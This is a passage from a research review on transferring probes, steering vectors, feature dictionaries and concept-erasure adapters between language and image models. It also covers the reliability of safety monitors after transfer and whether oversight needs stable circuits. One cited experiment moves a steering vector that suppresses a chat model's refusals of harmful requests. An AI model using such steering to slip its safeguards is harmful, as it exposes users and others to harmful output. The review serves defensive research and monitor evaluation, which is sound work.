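Most earlier work moved directions between models of different sizes in the same family, which share a tokenizer and much of their training data. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between two sizes each of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. For each pair, they trained a map each way at the same time, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other.

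Stitching means running the first layers of one model, translating the activations, and finishing in the other model. When GPT-2 small ran first and GPT-2 medium finished, the prediction error was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The translation therefore preserved what the small model had computed but couldn't supply what the medium model's early layers would have added. Stitching worked less well from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, where the error was 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models alone.

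Across eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the activations of Pythia-70m was about as accurate on Pythia-160m as a probe trained on Pythia-160m itself. The transferred probe needed no labelled examples from the larger model.

Steering results varied much more. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make a model answer in a particular language, then moved them from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The table shows how often the 9B model answered in the intended language for some of the 20 languages tested. Without steering, it almost never did.

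| Language | 9B model's own vector | Vector from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Vectors for languages that are common in web text tended to transfer better. The baseline is unreliable for French, where the 9B model's own vector failed but the borrowed one worked. The paper's summary score divides the borrowed vector's success by that of the model's own vector and caps the result at 1, so French is scored as perfect transfer.

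Transferred feature dictionaries needed more training. To use a small model's dictionary on a large model, Chen and colleagues translate the large model's activation into the small model's coordinates, apply the dictionary, and translate the reconstruction back. The share of variation left unexplained rose from 21% in Gemma-2-2B to 42% in Gemma-2-9B, and from 17% to 52% between the two Pythia models, partly because a transferred dictionary can use only as many dimensions as the small model has.

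The transferred dictionary was still a useful starting point. Training it further on Pythia-160m reached a high level of reconstruction with 30% to 50% less computation than starting from random weights. In GPT-2, features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. An average over the whole dictionary is therefore not a reliable way to predict how well a particular feature will transfer.

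### The Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that such maps exist because models with the same tokenizer and training data learn from a common set of features, and each model's activation space is a different projection of that set. An affine map, meaning a matrix plus an offset, should then connect the two models. This prediction is more specific than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which doesn't specify the form of the correspondence.

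The main tests used vectors from Gemma-2-2B to steer Gemma-2-9B. One experiment used a vector that stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests. The transferred vector had the same effect as the larger model's own, as judged by GPT-4.1 on 15 samples at each steering strength. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, transferred vectors also changed the larger model's preferences in ways similar to its own vectors.

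Oddly, they add the map's offset to the transferred steering vector. A steering vector is a change in an activation, so the offset should cancel. Including it adds the same extra vector for every concept, which could distort the result if the offset is large.

Their evidence from feature dictionaries is also weaker than they suggest. They used a linear map to predict each of the 16,384 feature vectors in the 2B model's dictionary from the same-numbered vector in the 9B model's dictionary, and report a total error of about 114. If each feature vector has length 1, as is common, predicting zero every time would give an error of 128. A linear fit to 3,584 unrelated inputs, one for each dimension of the 9B model's activations, would reduce that to about 113 by chance. Random matrices gave much larger errors in their test, but the comparison is fair only if the random vectors were as long as the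 real ones. Their steering experiments support the hypothesis better.

Other work from 2025 used different kinds of map. Oozeer and colleagues transferred safety interventions between models in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team mainly used a nonlinear network and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. They also trained the map on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee and colleagues studied the geometry shared by models' token embeddings and used linear maps to move steering vectors between models of different sizes.

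### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) has the largest jump in size so far, moving a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to models with up to 235 billion parameters. The direction makes a reasoning model write less text rechecking its work, such as paragraphs that begin with "Wait".

Vitenko built the steering vector with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the 1.7B model. One network describes an activation in words, and the other turns a description back into an activation. At 35 points where the model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the description to predict that the model would continue with the solution. The steering vector is the average change these edits made to the rebuilt activation.

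The next table shows how much shorter the answers to 400 mathematics problems became. A negative number means that they became longer.

| Target model | Direction from the 1.7B model | Direction built in the target | Random direction through the same map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | 26.7% | −6.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2% | 25.9% | −7.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% | not tested | −3.5% |

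The random result for the largest model comes from a separate set of development problems. The directions in the third column were computed differently from the borrowed direction, as the mean difference between two kinds of activation, so the borrowed direction's advantage may come from how Vitenko built it.

The savings are similar at every size partly because of how Vitenko chose the steering strength. Among the strengths that passed an accuracy check, Vitenko chose the one whose saving on development problems was closest to the 1.7B model's. The table therefore shows that the direction works in larger models once its strength is tuned there, but not that it works equally well in all of them. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on these problems, which were easy for the larger models. On harder competition problems, it fell by 3.2 to 5.6 points in the larger models.

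The reading tool transferred less well. Vitenko translated activations from the 8B and 30B models into the 1.7B model's coordinates, had the old networks describe them in words and rebuild them from the descriptions, and translated the results back. This preserved 33% of the variation in the 8B model and 39% in the 30B model, compared with 63% in the 1.7B model. Translation alone preserved 58% and 69%, so most of the loss came from putting the activations into words.

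The descriptions also contained little specific to the larger model. Vitenko compared points where both models had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. The descriptions reflected this difference only weakly, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. This may be a basic limit of the approach, because a map fitted to predict the small model's activations keeps what the two models share and tends to discard what only the larger one computes. The shared part is enough for a single steering vector, but a reader meant to reveal something new about the larger model also needs what the map discards.

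### Does the map do all the work?

A sceptic could say that none of these directions really transfers, because researchers fit a new map for every pair of models. A map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B has more than eight million adjustable entries, so it might be able to turn almost any vector into a useful one.

The control experiments mostly rule this out. Random directions sent through Vitenko's maps made answers longer instead of shorter. In Sadeghi and Becker's study, probes moved into Gemma with the wrong rule performed close to chance. The researchers also tried a map that can rotate activations but not stretch them. Probes moved this way kept 80% to 95% of their above-chance performance in 10 of the 12 cases, so most of the probe results don't depend on a very flexible map.

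Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps using only neutral text, so the maps could not have learned the concept directly from labelled examples. Direct learning is more of a concern in the work by Oozeer and colleagues, who fitted their map using the data that defined the steering vectors.

A successful transfer shows only that a linear map can connect the two models' representations of the concept. It doesn't show that the concept had the same direction in both models before the translation, or that the translated direction matches the one researchers would find in the target model. When Sadeghi and Becker moved sentiment vectors into Gemma, the translated vectors had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they steered the model about 70% as well.

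Fitting a map also requires access to both models' activations and a choice of layers to connect, and steering with a transferred direction usually requires a new strength. Anyone who has labelled examples can instead train a new probe on the target model, which will probably work better than a transferred one. A map is more useful when labels are scarce or there are many directions to transfer, because a single map can carry all of them. Chen and colleagues estimate that fitting maps between their Pythia models took about 1% of the computation needed to train a feature dictionary for the larger one.

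How well a map works depends on the text used to fit it. Chen and colleagues had weaker results with vectors for following instructions, such as instructions to answer in a required format. They suspect this was because the web text used to fit the map never contained the special markers that separate turns in a chat. Fitting a map on neutral text avoids training it on the concept, but that text can leave out the situations in which the concept matters.

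## What does weak transfer mean for safety tools meant to be reused?

Developers can reuse a safety tool in two ways. They can move the finished tool, such as a probe's weights and threshold, into the next model unchanged. Or they can keep only the recipe, meaning the training examples, the objective and the rule for choosing layers, and run it again on the new model. Moving a finished tool takes almost no work, while rerunning a recipe takes data, computing time and access to the new model's weights each time. Researchers have tried both in concept erasure, which changes an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept.

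### Moving an adapter between versions of Stable Diffusion

Most erasure methods rewrite a generator's own weights, so the result is tied to that model. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, left the weights alone and trained a small add-on, or adapter, for each concept. Where a layer would normally turn its input x into Wx, the layer with the adapter computes

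y = Wx + γ(r·x)s

Training sets the vectors r and s, while γ is a number up to 1 that depends on the prompt. If r·x = 3, s = (0, −2) and γ = 1, the adapter adds (0, −6) to the layer's output. Because r acts like a probe and s like a steering vector, the adapter transfers to a new model only if both directions still work there.

The factor γ weakens the adapter on prompts that have little to do with the concept. It is the larger of two scores: the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the concept's name, and the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. CLIP similarity alone was not enough, because a prompt that asked for Van Gogh's style by name scored only 0.46. Both scores depend only on the prompt, so γ needs no change for a new model.

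Lyu and colleagues trained their adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the nudity adapter reduced detected nudity by 85.3% over 4,703 risky prompts. They then moved adapters without retraining to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three popular community models. They support this transfer only with example images, in which the target concept disappears and other content stays. The transfer is plausible because directions often survive fine-tuning in language models, but a few images can't show how often the adapters fail. The paper also includes images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL. These models have layers of different sizes, so the images show that the training method works on them, but not that an existing adapter can be moved to them.

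Reusing adapters across models could save a lot of computing time. An adapter takes 1.2 GPU hours to train per concept, compared with 0.7 for ESD, an earlier fine-tuning method, but ESD requires new training for every model. For 20 concepts in five models, the researchers estimate 24.5 GPU hours for their method and 70.25 for ESD, including some image generation. This comparison assumes that a moved adapter works as well as one trained on the new model.

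### Sharing an edited text encoder

Generators that share a text encoder can also share an edit to it. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that methods designed for one image network need redesigning for another, whereas an edited CLIP encoder can be used in any generator that relies on CLIP. Researchers fine-tune the encoder on pairs of unsafe and safe prompts until it produces nearly the same vectors for both, so the image network receives a description of something harmless. This requires a large and carefully prepared dataset. Kim and Qi report no measurements of how well the edited encoder works in a second generator.

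The reasoning is sound for generators whose only text encoder is the same CLIP model. Basu and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by rewriting a single matrix in its encoder, so the encoder can have a lot of control over the image. But few newer generators share that setup. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different CLIP encoder, and SD-XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 each use more than one encoder. Editing one encoder leaves the concept's description intact in the others, so a developer would have to edit all of them.

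### Rerunning erasure recipes on diffusion transformers

When the design changes, developers usually have to rerun the recipe, and some recipes depend on a part that the new design lacks. SPEED is an erasure method that Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, developed for the matrices that process text in a U-Net's cross-attention layers. It changes a matrix W by ΔP, choosing Δ to minimize

‖(W + ΔP)C₁ − WC₂‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

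C₁ contains the text vectors of the concepts to erase, and C₂ contains those of harmless replacements. The matrix P removes any part of the change that would affect a list of concepts to keep. Suppose the vector for "dog" is (1, 0) and the vector for "Snoopy" is (1, 1). If "dog" is on the list, the change can depend only on the second number, so it alters the output for Snoopy but not for dogs.

SPEED erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in five seconds. A face recognizer then identified them in 6% of pictures, down from 90%. For 100 other celebrities the edit was meant to preserve, the recognizer's accuracy fell only from 90% to 86%. When a method is this fast, transferring a finished edit to a similar model saves very little time compared with rerunning the method there.

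Li and colleagues also adapted SPEED to Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer, but show only example images of the result. Ziv and Sharif (2026) explain in *Haste Makes Waste?* that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX have no cross-attention layers to edit, so such an adaptation edits the layers that first take in the text. They measured SPEED on three transformers that generate pictures in a few steps. In SD3.5 Turbo, it reduced the share of pictures with detected nudity only from 32.3% to 28.9%, and the effect was similarly small in the other two. These tests used a different concept and faster models, so they don't contradict the example images, but they show that a few successful images are weak evidence of a method's reliability.

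Recipes based on fine-tuning need a different adjustment. Older generators predict the noise in a picture, while FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 predict a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy picture at each step. ESD trains the edited model to produce the following target when the prompt names the concept:

target = v(no prompt) − η[v(concept) − v(no prompt)]

v is the original model's prediction, and η sets the strength. If one entry of the prediction is 2 without a prompt and 5 with "Van Gogh", and η is 1, the target is 2 − (5 − 2) = −1. The edited model therefore moves away from the concept. The same formula works whether the model predicts noise or velocity.

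Gao and colleagues designed EraseAnything (2025) specifically for FLUX-type models. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), the method applies ESD's target to velocities and penalizes attention to the concept's tokens. It trains a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix.

*GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the few existing adaptations to these models either fail to erase harmful content reliably or erase too much. In one test, EraseFlow, a leading method, preserved only 16.7% of the celebrities it was supposed to keep, compared with 74.7% for the paper's own method. Testing only the target concept would miss this kind of failure.

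### Distilled image generators

Ziv and Sharif tested both kinds of reuse on "student" models, which learn to produce in four steps roughly what a "teacher" model produces in 28 or 50. They gave each model 1,000 prompts for pictures with nudity and used a detector, NudeNet, to count the pictures that contained it. The table shows the results of running each recipe separately on the teacher and on the student.

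| Erasure recipe | SD3.5 Large (teacher) | SD3.5 Turbo (student) | FLUX Dev (teacher) | FLUX SCFM (student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE, a direct weight edit | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |

The students were less safe than their teachers even before erasure, and every erasure method left more nudity in the student's outputs than in the teacher's. ESD, which dates from the U-Net era, did better than EraseAnything on both teachers. The researchers had searched for new strengths and learning rates for the methods they tested, so an old method can work on a new design after retuning.

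For EraseAnything, they also loaded the adapter trained on the teacher into the student. This worked better than training an adapter on the student directly, though the student still didn't become as safe as the erased teacher. In the FLUX pair, it also worked better than erasing the concept from the teacher and then distilling the result. Reusing a trained tool can therefore work better than repeating its training on the new model, although this result covers only one method and one concept.

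A likely reason is that distillation distorts the difference v(concept) − v(no prompt), which fine-tuning methods like ESD rely on. For nudity, this difference in SD3.5 Turbo had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with its teacher's, and it was also longer. The similarity was higher for FLUX SCFM, at 0.64, because its distillation was lighter. Fine-tuning the student directly therefore pushes it in a poor direction, while the teacher's adapter is based on the direction before distillation distorted it.

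Ziv and Sharif then adapted the recipe to distilled models. Their version, DICE, trains evenly across noise levels, because the distortion is worst in very noisy pictures, and it penalizes departures from the student's original output. After DICE, NudeNet detected nudity in 3.2% of SD3.5 Turbo's pictures and 5.3% of FLUX SCFM's, less than in the teachers' pictures after ESD. But a second detector, SD-Checker, flagged 43% and 42% of the students' pictures, compared with 39% and 33% for the teachers after ESD. Whether DICE closes the gap therefore depends on the detector used.

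### What a lower AUC does to a monitor

For a monitoring probe, even a small loss in transfer can matter a great deal, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.95 and keeps 85% of its above-chance performance in a new model, which is within the range that Sadeghi and Becker found for probes moved between model families. Its new AUC is

0.5 + 0.85 × (0.95 − 0.5) ≈ 0.88

We can estimate missed cases and false alarms from this if we assume that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two normal distributions of equal width. The gap d between their averages then shrinks from 2.33 to 1.68 standard deviations, by the formula AUC = Φ(d/√2). We also assume that one request in 1,000 is harmful, so a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones.

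| How the developer sets the threshold | AUC | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 1% of harmless requests | 0.95 | 500 | 500 | 9,990 |
| Flag 1% of harmless requests | 0.88 | 259 | 741 | 9,990 |
| Catch 90% of harmful requests | 0.95 | 900 | 100 | about 148,000 |
| Catch 90% of harmful requests | 0.88 | 900 | 100 | about 345,000 |

A modest-sounding fall in AUC halves the number of harmful requests caught, or more than doubles the false alarms. Even in the original model, about 95% of the requests flagged at the stricter threshold are harmless. A probe like this can't reasonably block requests by itself, but it can select which ones get a slower, more expensive check. After the transfer, a developer has to send more than twice as many requests to that check to keep catching 90% of the harmful ones.

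Smaller losses matter too. The largest drop that Tsatsos found on XSTest was 0.011. Under the same assumptions, a drop of that size, from 0.95 to 0.939, would reduce the share of harmful requests caught from 50% to 44% when the probe flags 1% of harmless requests.

The table also assumes that the developer resets the threshold for the new model. If the developer keeps the old threshold and every score rises by half a standard deviation, false alarms increase from about 10,000 to 34,000. If every score falls by the same amount, the probe with an AUC of 0.88 catches only about 126 of the 1,000 harmful requests. AUC doesn't change in either case, so a developer who checks only AUC will miss the problem. Tsatsos saw a milder form of it in distilled models.

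Real scores may not follow normal distributions, and the assumption that they do is least reliable for extreme scores, which determine the result at a strict threshold. A developer should therefore measure missed cases and false alarms directly instead of calculating them from AUC.

### Does oversight require stable circuits?

Bali and colleagues call the stability of circuits across model instances an "essential yet underappreciated prerequisite for scalable oversight", meaning supervision that keeps up with increasingly capable AI. They worry about fields such as medicine, finance and nuclear power, where a single failure can have serious consequences. For example, researchers might train a model on data about a disease, find the circuit behind its diagnoses and treat it as an explanation of the disease. If retraining from another random seed produces a different circuit, the explanation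 may be spurious.

This argument is strongest for claims about more than one model, but a monitor may only need to work in the deployed model. If an attention head reliably indicates a dangerous behaviour in the model where researchers tested it, a monitor can use that head there even if a retrained copy would use another. The circuit needs to be stable across retraining only if the developer wants to reuse it in a retrained model.

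Developers may also be able to make their models' circuits more stable through their choice of training settings. For example, a company that expects to retrain a model could use AdamW, which often made heads more stable in the small models that Bali and colleagues trained.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), whom Bali and colleagues cite, argue that AI systems are too complex to reverse-engineer neuron by neuron or circuit by circuit, and prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons. A linear probe on the residual stream fits this approach. The stream varied less than the attention heads between retrained copies, but its coordinates can still differ, so the developer would need a new probe or a fitted map between the two copies' coordinates.

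### If automated search could find every circuit

Trott argues against the view that transfer will stop mattering because software will soon find the relevant parts of each new model automatically. Trott accepts that such software could reduce the need to predict what an unexamined model contains, but thinks a theory of generalization would still be useful. Researchers could use it to describe in what respects two models are alike, which is itself a measure of scientific progress. They would also need a shared vocabulary to compare the huge number of findings about individual models that automated tools would produce.

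This reply is a stronger argument for the science than for reusing tools. A developer who only wants a working monitor for the next release could accept both points and still rerun the search for each release. SPEED already comes close to allowing this in image generators, since it runs in seconds.

Finding a candidate location is only part of the work, because an automated search will usually return some set of heads or layers whether or not the model depends on them. Developers still have to test the result on labelled examples. With 100 harmful requests, the margin of error on the share caught is about 10 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall from 50% to 26%. But if one request in 1,000 is harmful, finding 100 of them in ordinary traffic means labelling about 100,000 requests. Prompts written for the test take less work to collect, but a threshold that works on them can fail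 on real requests.

Access is another obstacle. To load a teacher's adapter into its student, a developer needs the teacher's weights, and the two models must have the same architecture. The teacher of FLUX Schnell, a popular fast generator, isn't public, so outside developers have to run a recipe on the student instead. Some options also take too much computing time. Ziv and Sharif did not test erasure before distillation for the SD3.5 pair because they would have had to distill the model again.

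Limited access also hinders research on transfer. Trott notes that most models come without alternative seeds or training checkpoints, and that companies and researchers release models for their own purposes, not to provide a representative sample. Open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2 help, but only the company behind a commercial chatbot, or someone with similar access, can test whether a probe still works after the chatbot's next update.

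### Checks for each kind of model change

How much a developer has to repeat depends on what changed. The table shows a reasonable starting point for each case, assuming access to the model's weights and activations.

| Change | Try first | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The old probe, dictionary or adapter | Missed cases and false alarms at the threshold in use; whether feature labels still hold; steering strength |
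| Distillation or pruning | The old tool and a rerun of the recipe, side by side | How safe the model is without the tool; whether it still performs well |
| Longer training | The old heads or layers | What happens when each is switched off in the new checkpoint |
| New seed or size | A new probe at a similar relative depth, or a fitted map if labels are scarce | Performance on labelled examples; comparison with a random direction |
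| New text encoder | The erasure recipe, applied to every encoder | Whether the concept still appears; damage to related concepts |
| New design | A new search with the old procedure | Comparison with random layers; a causal test of the intended use |

Fine-tuning needs closer attention when it targets the behaviour the tool monitors. After safety training, for example, it makes sense to build a new steering vector for refusal even if the old probe for harmful requests still passes its tests.

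Erasure tools need to be tested for damage to other concepts as well as for removal of the target. Fine-tuning only the located blocks of PixArt-α limited the damage to other styles, but a model with a different design requires a new search for those blocks. The test should include concepts close to the target, such as other painters or celebrities, because damage often appears there first. It should also use more than one detector, since NudeNet and SD-Checker gave very different results for the same edited models.

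A company that uses a model through an online service usually can't read the model's activations, so it can't run its own probe. The provider may also update the model at any time without the company knowing. The company therefore has to regularly run a fixed set of test prompts to notice when the model's behaviour changes.
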